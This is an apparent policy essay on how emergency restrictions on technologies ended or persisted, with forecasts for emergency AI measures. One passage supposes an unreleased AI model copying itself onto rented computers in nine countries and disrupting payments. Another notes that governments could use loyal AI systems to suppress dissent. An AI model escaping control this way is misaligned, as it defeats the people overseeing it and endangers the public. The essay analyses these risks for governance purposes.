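The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes at other reactors of the same make and stopped licensing new ones. It did not grant another full operating licence until August 1980, about 17 months after the accident. By then it had drawn up a long list of requirements, including better instruments, training on simulators and emergency plans for the surrounding area. More than 40 reactors under construction at the time of the accident eventually met these requirements and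 started up.

The undamaged reactor next door took much longer to restart. Unit 1 had been closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the commission ordered it to stay closed. It restarted in October 1985, after six and a half years. Engineers had answered most of the technical questions well before that, but it was harder to settle whether the owner could be trusted to run the reactor, especially after investigators found that some operators had cheated in their licensing exams.

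American utilities began cancelling orders for nuclear plants in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The stricter rules adopted after the accident worsened a decline that people often blame on the accident itself. The first American reactors to be both started and completed after the accident, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and in 2024 its owner announced a plan to reopen it to supply Microsoft's data centres.

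### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

Japan had 54 reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The rest closed one by one, without a single order, because Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months and the authorities would not let them start again. A new regulator took over in 2012 and issued stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power in July 2013. To restart, a reactor has to pass the regulator's review, and by custom the prefecture's governor and the local mayor also have to agree. Courts have halted several reactors that had already passed the review. Apart from two that ran for a little over a year, none restarted until August 2015.

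According to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*, the country had 33 operable reactors on 1 October 2026, and 15 of them had restarted. Ten of the other 18 had applied to restart by July. The owners have scrapped the remaining 21 reactors of the original fleet, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. The most recent restart was unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months offline. It was the first by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi.

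Passing the review does not guarantee a restart. JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a table from the industry's national association, shows that the Tokai 2 reactor won approval in September 2018 and was still closed in August 2026. It stayed closed partly because its owner found gaps in the structure of a new seawall. The regulator rejected another reactor, Tsuruga 2, in November 2024 because of a suspected active fault beneath the site, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

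A third application failed this year. In January it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and in July the regulator announced that the company had also tried to hide data from investigators. In September the company withdrew its application for two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). A test for reopening can therefore keep a plant closed for good reasons, but it depends on honest evidence from a company that wants to pass.

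Pressure to reopen Japan's reactors has come largely from energy prices. Japan replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with imported fuel. As reactors restarted and solar power grew, electricity generation from gas fell every year after 2017, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, links the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart to demand for electricity during this year's oil crisis. In February 2025 the government dropped its promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible, which had been in every energy plan since 2014. Some harms from the shutdown attracted far less attention. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more than 1,200 died of cold as a result between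 2011 and 2014.

Germany permanently closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident, although it had no comparable tsunami risk. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' working lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. In May an official safety commission reported that German plants were generally robust and found no technical reason to close them at once. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed in June, voting 513 to 79 to keep the seven and an eighth, troubled reactor closed and to set closing dates for the other nine.

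Germany's nuclear phase-out was as much an old proposal as a reaction to Fukushima. The anti-nuclear movement was several decades old, and an earlier government had legislated for a gradual exit in 2002. The new law set no conditions that owners could meet to keep their reactors open. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for only three and a half months past their deadline, until April 2023. By then the state had agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Dismantling is under way, and the chancellor ruled out a return to nuclear power in March 2026, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

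### Genetic engineering

The best-known voluntary halt in science came from worry about a planned experiment, not from an accident. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to combine a bacterial virus with a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the result might infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. Researchers seem to have complied.

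The general halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the suspected risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and still forbade the most worrying experiments.

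Because the work continued under these rules, evidence about its dangers accumulated. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ. Researchers also put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that this was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no federal approval in advance. Human insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, went on sale in the same period. NIH could change the guidelines without waiting for Congress because more than a dozen bills to regulate the research had been introduced there and none had passed.

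Asilomar is widely admired, though the scientists who judged the risk wanted to do the research, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. The NIH guidelines that followed set up local committees to review experiments. These committees have survived for half a century and may soon have more to do. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, including natural germs that cause disease, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. AIP (2026), an association of physics societies, reported an objection that researchers might not report accidents if the new rules made their names public. The proposal was still under consideration in late November.

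### Research on dangerous viruses

Restrictions on gain-of-function research have been less settled. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these lapses involved gain-of-function experiments, but some scientists had been warning about such work since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt affected about twenty projects, and NIH soon let roughly half resume.

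The funding pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. An expert panel had deliberated and consultants had produced a risk-benefit study of more than a thousand pages, but neither showed that the experiments were safe. Officials resumed funding because they had agreed that a government committee would review proposals for the riskiest work. The committee reviewed only a handful of proposals in the years that followed.

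The pandemic revived the issue of gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, to last until officials wrote a stricter policy. They had 120 days, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in September with nothing published. The new policy was dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

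The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven broad kinds of experiment, such as those that make a germ spread more easily or weaken the effect of a vaccine, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might fall into these categories. The new rules cover all germs, while the earlier ones focused on a limited list. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the review body exists and the funding agencies have issued guidance, which was due by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes still showed the research as paused.

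About 40 projects remain suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a rule about pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

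The policy requires a review at least every four years, but the suspended projects cannot go ahead until administrative steps are completed. These steps require no new findings about the danger, and researchers can do nothing to speed them up.

### The 737 MAX

Investigators understood the two 737 MAX crashes fairly quickly. New flight-control software relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots, who had been told little about the software, could not recover. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

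It set these main conditions for return:

- The software must compare two sensors, activate only once for each event, and never overpower the pilot.
- Airlines must separate some of the wiring and update the cockpit displays.
- Every pilot must train on the new procedures in a simulator.
- Each aircraft must pass a sensor test and make a flight without passengers before it goes back into service.

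Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil ran their own reviews because the crashes had damaged their trust in the FAA. China waited longest, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion and left airlines with hundreds of jets they could not use, so both had strong reasons to meet the conditions and press for a decision.

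Some of the response outlasted the grounding. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. One provision required a newer cockpit-alert system in any aircraft certified more than two years later, but Congress exempted two versions of the MAX before the deadline. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each finished MAX as fit to fly, and began returning part of it only in September 2025.

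Regulators can deal with a narrow fault much faster, as they did in a second grounding. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, told airlines which bolts and fittings to inspect, and let the planes return to service after about three weeks. Bolts missing from the panel pointed to bad work in Boeing's factory, so the FAA also capped the company's production and kept the original cap for more than a year and a half.

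### Shoes at the airport

On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers overpowered him. American screeners began asking many travellers to take off their shoes, and in August 2006 the Transportation Security Administration made this compulsory. The rule lasted almost 19 years, until Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it on 8 July 2025, citing better scanners and other layers of security.

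The TSA had set no test for dropping the shoe rule, and travellers had little reason to fight it. If each passenger lost one minute, 900 million screenings a year would waste 15 million hours, but nobody would organise a campaign over a minute. An official who dropped the rule a month before another shoe bomb would have lost their career. The TSA instead relaxed it in stages, and from about 2011 it let young children, older people and members of a paid scheme for vetted travellers keep their shoes on. Airports in Europe had never routinely required most passengers to remove them. By 2025 the long record of people flying safely in their shoes could have justified ending the rule years earlier.

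The limit on liquids, which dates from a plot that British police broke up in August 2006, has lasted even longer in the United States. Some British airports with newer scanners began allowing two-litre bottles in 2025.

Other measures from the same period have a much better reputation, such as the reinforced cockpit doors that regulators required after the attacks of September 2001. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. But the doors also carry a risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people.

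### What made relaxation possible

The table compares the main restrictions on three points that might explain what happened to them.

| Restriction | Was the cause known? | Was there a test for return? | Who visibly bore the cost? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Yes | Yes, detailed | Boeing and airlines | Ended after 20 months |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Yes | Yes, including the owner's competence | The owner | Reopened after six and a half years |
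| Japanese reactors | Yes | Yes, plus local consent | Households and industry | 15 of 33 operable reactors back after 15 years |
| German reactors | Yes, but the hazard differed | No | Owners, later compensated | Permanent closure |
| Genetic engineering, 1974 | No accident | Yes, secure laboratories | Researchers | General halt ended after seven months; rules relaxed from 1979 |
| Virus research, 2014 | Laboratory errors of another kind | A review procedure | A small group of researchers | Ended after 38 months |
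| Virus research, 2025 | Disputed | New rules and a review body | A small group of researchers | Still paused in late November 2026 |
| Shoe removal | Yes | No | Travellers, a minute at a time | Ended after almost 19 years |
| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Yes, but the rule dealt with something else | Yes, for each drug | Some patients, from the 1980s | Still law, with faster routes |

Knowing the cause of an accident helped lift restrictions only when it led to a condition that someone could meet, such as a specific repair. Boeing could rewrite one piece of software, and airlines could tighten four bolts. People also knew why Fukushima Daiichi had failed, but that did little to save reactors in Bavaria.

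An agreed test for lifting a restriction seems to matter more. Of the two restrictions without one, one lasted 19 years and the other has not ended, while most of the others loosened once someone had met the conditions. A test changes the argument from whether a technology is acceptable to whether a particular aircraft or reactor has passed. It also protects officials, who can point to the result if something later goes wrong. But passing may not be enough. In Japan, a governor or a judge can still block a reactor that the regulator has approved.

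When restrictions were relaxed depended largely on whether the people they harmed could see the harm. Airlines, AIDS patients and Japanese households all knew how a restriction was hurting them. The people who died in cold homes did not, and neither did patients who might have benefited from a drug that nobody developed. Pressure to relax a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the rule does. Virologists know exactly how the funding pause hurts them, but they are few and much of the public distrusts their work.

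Safety data accumulate only if someone is allowed to keep using the technology. The 1976 guidelines let genetic engineering experiments continue in secure laboratories, which produced evidence about their safety. Letting children and vetted travellers keep their shoes on at airport security likewise produced evidence about the risk from shoes. A complete ban on a line of research produces almost no such evidence, so after ten years the ban's supporters and critics may know little more than they did at the start.

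These are nine well-known cases, and the helpful conditions often occurred together, so nobody can say how much each condition contributed. The 737 MAX case had nearly all of them, and the FAA could also lift its own order. NIH had the same freedom with its guidelines. Parliament enacted Germany's nuclear exit, so a government that wanted to reverse it would have needed both a parliamentary majority and a working reactor.

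How long a restriction lasts doesn't show whether it was a mistake. Almost nobody now argues that companies should be free to sell a medicine without first testing whether it is poisonous. Economists who think the FDA is too slow mostly criticize the 1962 requirements. The training and equipment rules that followed Three Mile Island are also well regarded. American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, with fewer serious faults. Better management and the industry's own inspection body, founded after the accident, deserve part of the credit.

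## Which emergency AI measures would be likely to last?

An order switching off one AI model and a duty to report AI accidents could both pass in the week after a disaster, but they probably wouldn't last equally long. The history of emergency powers and of restrictions on technologies suggests that a measure is more likely to last when:

- an agency, company or group of voters benefits from keeping it;
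- the people who pay for it are scattered or don't notice the cost, so they don't organise against it;
- it stays in force if nobody acts;
- nobody can observe that the danger is over;
- officials or companies have built up staff, data or equipment that they would otherwise have to give up.

Nobody has measured how much each condition matters, but inertia alone is clearly powerful. Just under 80% of the policies that voters in American states narrowly approved by referendum were in force a hundred years later, compared with just under 40% of those they narrowly rejected. This is most likely because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Policies that were likely to get more attention afterwards lasted somewhat less well. AI will probably stay in the news, so rules about it may be less secure than these figures suggest.

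New rules can also provoke people into organising against them. Patashnik (2019) argues in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that this particularly threatens policies that serve scattered or poorly organised groups. Policies that protect people from AI disasters serve such groups.

A measure's legal form affects whether it lasts by default. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes statutes as slow to pass but durable, and executive rules as fast to issue but some of them easy to revoke. Duties set by statute can still be delayed, as when the European Union postponed those for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

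### What is different about AI

Many emergencies have a recognisable end, such as an armistice. But AI developers keep producing more capable models, so officials may never be able to say that the danger has passed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax a limit on AI training. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

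A year without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the limit itself might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could even cause an accident deliberately. Companies would work hard to pass any test that let them resume, whether or not passing it made their systems safe. Finke describes one possible test, in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the system faced an open public challenge, several people did so within five days.

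A control can also stop working while it remains law. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, 10 chips could produce the same result in the same time after about six years at the slower rate, or twenty months at the faster one. Copying a finished model is even easier, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

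Governments could respond by lowering the limit and inspecting smaller groups of chips. The control would then affect more people every year just to stay as effective. Observers could mistake this growth for a ratchet, and officials could use it as an excuse to expand the control more than necessary.

AI companies have strong financial reasons to seek repeal of emergency measures. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price presumably expect better models.

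Rivalry with China gives American politicians reasons both to repeal controls and to keep them. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so a seven-month pause that China did not match could erase it. The rivalry also protects export controls, chip tracking and security rules at AI laboratories, because anyone proposing to repeal them would risk looking weak on China. If both countries joined a pause, each would have a reason to stay in it while it could verify the other's compliance, and would probably leave soon after losing that ability.

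### Forecasts for eight kinds of measure

Suppose a democracy with large AI companies adopts a measure within six months of an AI disaster that kills several hundred people. The table gives the chance that the measure, or a milder permanent version of it, is still in force five years later. These figures are judgements based on the conditions above, because nobody has the data to calculate them.

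| Measure | Chance of lasting five years | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order for a named model | 10% | An order still blocks a commercially valuable model a year after its developer passed an agreed safety test |
| Access restriction | 65% | Officials lift it within two years, although no open model has the same ability |
| Training pause | 15% | A pause still binds the leading developers after two years, with no matching limit in China |
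| Reporting duty | 90% | The legislature repeals it within five years and puts nothing in its place |
| Licensing | 60% | The largest licensed developers campaign for repeal and win |
| Monitoring of computing power | 80% | Officials end the monitoring within five years and delete the records |
| New agency | 85% | The government abolishes it and no other body takes over its work |
| State control of a laboratory | 25% | The government keeps full control for five years, although rival companies have equally good models |

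The power to issue shutdown orders is much more likely to last than any single order. An order puts most of its cost on one company and its customers, who know whom to blame. The government sets up almost nothing new to enforce it, and often a single official can lift it. Developers also replace their models frequently, so an order left in place may soon apply to an obsolete model. The power to issue orders, by contrast, burdens no one between emergencies. When the June 2026 order ended after 18 days, the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing it.

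Access restrictions could last because they fall on people with less influence, such as foreigners, independent researchers and small firms that cannot get official approval. Large approved customers keep the model and may like having it to themselves. The developer will have built software to check users, and may keep using it to avoid blame. The main threat to these restrictions is that open models catch up and make them pointless. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. With that gap, people could freely download a model in May that has an ability the government restricted in January. Officials might keep the restriction anyway, since lifting it could look careless.

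A training pause that let people keep using existing models would anger fewer customers than a shutdown. People who might have benefited from a better model would not know what they had missed. But the companies and investors who lost money would be a rich and well-organised lobby, and they could repeatedly warn about China. A pause based on a limit on computing power might also become less effective without being repealed, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers could still train.

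The wording of the law could greatly change this forecast. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Opponents would need a new law to remove a permanent ban, so it might have a 40% chance of lasting five years.

Reporting duties meet most of the conditions for lasting. They cost a large developer very little, the agency that receives the reports will want to keep getting them, and nobody can promise that there will be no more accidents. *Between Niti and Nyaya* finds that executive rules meant to make AI use visible persisted across administrations, which offers some support. A more realistic danger than repeal is that companies will go on filing reports that nobody has time to read.

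Licensing is hard to pass but also hard to remove. Developers would fight it at first, but those that obtained licences would have a reason to keep it, because it would give them an advantage over newcomers. Companies that never started because of licensing could not lobby against it. The licensing body would also acquire examiners and perhaps income from fees. American drug approval, which shares most of these features, has lasted since 1938.

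A fixed technical threshold for licences would soon be out of date. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill Sanders supports would let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes. That would keep the rule useful for longer, but would also let officials extend it to systems Congress never had in mind.

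Monitoring of computing power could outlast an emergency, partly because the equipment would remain in place. Barnett suggests that governments could require new AI chips to contain location trackers that nobody can turn off. Chips made under an emergency rule would still contain the trackers after the rule expired. Security agencies would find other uses for the data, most obviously to detect chips being smuggled to China. Data-centre owners could pass the cost on to customers through price rises too small to notice.

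A new AI agency would be more likely to last than its powers. The US government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice and has a budget of about $10 million a year, by Kornbluh's figures, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. The Supreme Court has also let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. An AI agency could therefore survive for decades and do very little. There is perhaps a 50% chance that it would still be using its original enforcement powers after five years. Kornbluh suggests improving those odds with independent funding and rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses its deadlines.

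State control of AI laboratories already has advocates. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control, arguing that every major technological revolution brings similar demands. A takeover would be difficult to sustain because shareholders would want their company back or compensation, researchers could resign, and rival companies would keep improving their models. The US government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them in 1920.

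State control would be much more likely to last if the laboratory had a model far ahead of any other, because military and intelligence officials would then have good reason to keep it. Even returning the shares would not fully restore the earlier situation, because officials would still know the laboratory's methods and might have classified some of its work or kept copies of its models.

### When is it wrong for a measure to last?

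Some people mainly fear that governments would never give up emergency powers over AI. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that worry about catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for officials to invoke such powers before any emergency has happened. By early December Bernie Sanders had declared AI a national emergency, although only the president has the power to do so (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

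Governments could also use AI to stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how automated surveillance could help an authoritarian regime identify dissenters. The regime could also rely less on human supporters, whose loyalty may waver, and more on loyal AI systems that it could copy. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to constrain AI research, but they accept that a badly drafted power to slow it could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

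*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) shows how a well-meaning government could make such abuse easier. It models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, as they might in an emergency. To keep those decisions lawful, officials write standard checks that each decision has to pass. A later government that wants to punish its opponents can then revise its justifications until they pass, without having to persuade large numbers of civil servants. Clearer rules and better records make open law-breaking easier to catch, but once these deter it, further precision can also make the checks easier to exploit. A later democratic government may find it hard to scale the system back far enough to remove the danger. Peterson's argument is mathematical, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it would.

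Others fear the opposite, that governments will drop controls while the danger is still growing. Barnett lists 15 developments that could weaken governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. They could reverse the growth of AI companies' political influence, for example, but would find it almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also thinks there may be no clear warning before a point of no return, so he wants governments to act early.

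The danger could also grow much faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems took over AI research completely, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that research effort remains as productive as it has been and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, slows progress. A legislature that reviewed its AI law once a year would then face ten years' worth of progress, at today's pace, between reviews.

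Fear of irreversible harm supports both sides, because a government that used AI to entrench itself might be as hard to remove as a released model is to recall. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful, lasting political order as medium even under the worldwide halt they favour, and as high under a US national project to build advanced AI. So it makes sense to ask how much power over citizens each measure gives the state. Requiring laboratories to report accidents gives it very little, but control of the most capable model could give it a great deal.

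A measure's persistence is a problem only if the measure is no longer justified. Under Vermeule's standard of the rational legislature, a measure is justified if legislators with today's evidence would adopt it now. They might refuse because the danger has passed, or because the measure no longer reduces it enough to justify its burdens. For example, they would have no reason to adopt a training limit that anyone can evade with ten chips, even if AI has become more dangerous. But a reporting duty that still produces useful warnings remains justified, even if the accident that prompted it could never happen again.

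People who accept this standard can still disagree about who has to prove the case. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until researchers had good reason to be confident that work could resume safely. Finke would give governments five years to set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and to agree on those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. But a renewal requirement does not guarantee a real decision. In Israel, according to *Permanent Emergency*, the yearly renewal of the state of emergency has become increasingly routine.

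### An accident with a known cause

Suppose an AI agent that manages a regional grid misreads a faulty data feed during a cold spell and cuts power to two million homes for four days. About 300 people die. Within three weeks, engineers reproduce the failure in a simulator and find that the agent treated missing readings as zeros.

In the first week, the government orders every grid operator to switch off its AI agents, sends inspectors to look for similar faults, and requires companies to report AI failures in essential services. The shutdown probably ends within six months, because the agents save operators money and engineers can specify exactly what a repaired agent has to do.

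The government would probably keep a rule that a person must approve any large disconnection, because it is cheap and easy to defend, and it would probably keep the reporting duty too. Once the inspectors had finished with the grid operators, they might start visiting water companies. The number of serious faults they found there would help to show whether this was a sensible extension or a way to protect their jobs.

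This forecast assumes the fault is confined to one product. If engineers found that the underlying general-purpose model made the same mistake in hospitals and banks, officials would have good reason to keep more of the restrictions for longer.

### A loss of control with a disputed cause

Suppose copies of an unreleased model appear on rented computers in nine countries and disrupt card payments for two weeks. Officials find and shut down 40 copies. The developer blames a criminal with stolen passwords. Outside investigators think the model acted on its own, but the records that could settle the matter are missing.

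The government halts all large training runs, requires data centres to report on their biggest customers, and puts its own officials in charge of the laboratory. It has no obvious test for ending any of these measures. Better security might be enough if the developer is right, but every similar model may be dangerous if the investigators are right. Nobody can prove that there are only forty copies, either.

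Even with so much doubt, the government would probably keep only the measures with the weakest opponents. Within months, companies would argue that one criminal's actions did not justify punishing a whole industry, and that Chinese developers were catching up. The government might exempt military work from the pause, then safety research, and finally let the pause end. It might also return the laboratory to its owners but leave a few officials there. Monitoring of data centres would continue, because there would never be an obvious moment to stop looking for missing copies. Police forces would soon ask to use the records in ordinary investigations.

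The government would then have dropped the pause, which most directly addressed the investigators' fears, and kept the monitoring, which revealed the most about ordinary customers. If the model did act on its own, and its successors are more capable, ending the pause could be a disastrous mistake. The monitoring would help only if a hidden copy of the model needed a large data centre, but Barnett points out that a few chips can already run a frontier model.

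## Which limits on emergency powers have worked?

In both imagined AI emergencies above, what the government kept depended mainly on who objected. Many constitutions and statutes contain provisions meant to end emergency powers even when few people object. An end date that only a new vote can extend has the best record, although legislatures often renew such powers with little thought. Courts have also stopped some emergency measures, usually after a long delay.

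### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause changes what happens if legislators do nothing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that permanent and temporary laws differ only in this default, since a legislature can always repeal one or extend the other. The default matters because passing any law is hard. Elbridge Gerry made this argument when the first US Congress debated whether a tax on imports should have an end date. Without one, he said, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

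American legislatures of that period often put end dates on coercive laws. Every early state riot act except Connecticut's expired after one to three years. The Sedition Act of 1798, which the government used to prosecute its critics, expired in March 1801. The Constitution still forbids Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that rule because it would make legislators reconsider the army in public and give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm.

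An end date also makes a measure less valuable to the people who profit from it. Suppose a surveillance programme is worth *v* a year to the companies that supply it, and they value each later year at 90% of the one before. A programme that is certain to be permanent is worth *v* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*v*. One that is certain to end after three years is worth *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*. The companies therefore have less reason to lobby for its adoption. But Gersen warns that legislators may like short laws because interest groups have to court them again before every renewal.

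*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws studied had expired. Some presumably dealt with problems that went away on their own. It also reports that temporary laws rose from 3.5% of the laws passed by Israel's first parliament to 15.4% of those passed by its nineteenth.

Counterterrorism powers have a worse record. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) cites case studies by John Finn and John Ip in which legislatures often extended such powers without learning or debating anything new. When a power did lapse, it was often because of political changes that had little to do with the deadline.

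Motsenok and colleagues also ran experiments testing whether people judge existing measures more favorably than new ones. They asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting the security service use physical force in interrogations. When the policy was new, 59% approved. When it was already in force, 75% wanted to extend it, although nobody had told them whether it worked. Six months in force raised support about as much as five years did.

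Calling the policy temporary did not significantly change support when people saw only one version. But about one in nine people who rejected a permanent version then accepted a six-month one. The participants were members of the public considering a single policy, so legislators might behave differently.

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues that end dates make matters worse, because legislators who worry about a security bill vote for it as a temporary measure and their successors then renew it. Berman blames mistaken assumptions about how much the world will have changed by the deadline, and a failure to allow for the president's influence over security policy. This objection is weaker for laws passed right after a catastrophe. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, so it would almost certainly have passed without end dates.

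An expiry date is most useful when legislators know what they are renewing. Congress renewed Section 215, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk, seven times before reforming the programme in 2015. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the reform needed both the expiry date and Edward Snowden's leaks. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* adds that the leaks were two years old by then, and that without an expiry date the debate might have gone on longer and left the programme intact.

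The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 is evidence that legislators will sometimes let even a prized power expire. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress appeared to be in no hurry to act. But the lapse was less risky than it looked, because collection could continue until March 2027.

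Congress put no end date on its 2001 authorisation of military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and presidents later used it against groups that did not exist in 2001. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) says an end date would almost certainly have led to a narrower law over time. That seems too confident, because Section 215 of the Patriot Act had an end date and Congress repeatedly renewed it.

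Legislators can use renewal to narrow a measure, so renewal isn't always a failure. In 2002 Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Gersen expected insurers to be candid, since they would soon need to ask Congress for help again. Instead they testified that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, and did not emphasise that they had also needed government help with floods and earthquakes. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses generally give lawmakers better information, and this case supports that view. But Congress did make the scheme less generous when renewing it in 2005. The minimum loss that triggers government payments has since risen from $5 million to $200 million.

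Gersen calls the record of temporary laws after 2001 mixed but still recommends them as the normal response to newly recognised risks, because legislators are likely to misjudge such risks at first.

### An end date or a duty to review

Some laws only require officials or legislators to review a power periodically. If nobody does the review, the power continues, as happened when Congress ignored the reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires every six months. An end date also achieves little if the person using the power can extend it alone, as presidents do each year with the emergency over Iran.

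In the late 1970s about half the American states adopted some form of regular review for government agencies or their rules. Many legislators soon tired of the reviews, which took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, however, finds fairly consistent economic gains from end dates on agencies, although their size varied by state. End dates on rules also helped, but only when the legislature examined the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless someone acted to save it; otherwise the dates became symbolic.

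### Escalating majorities

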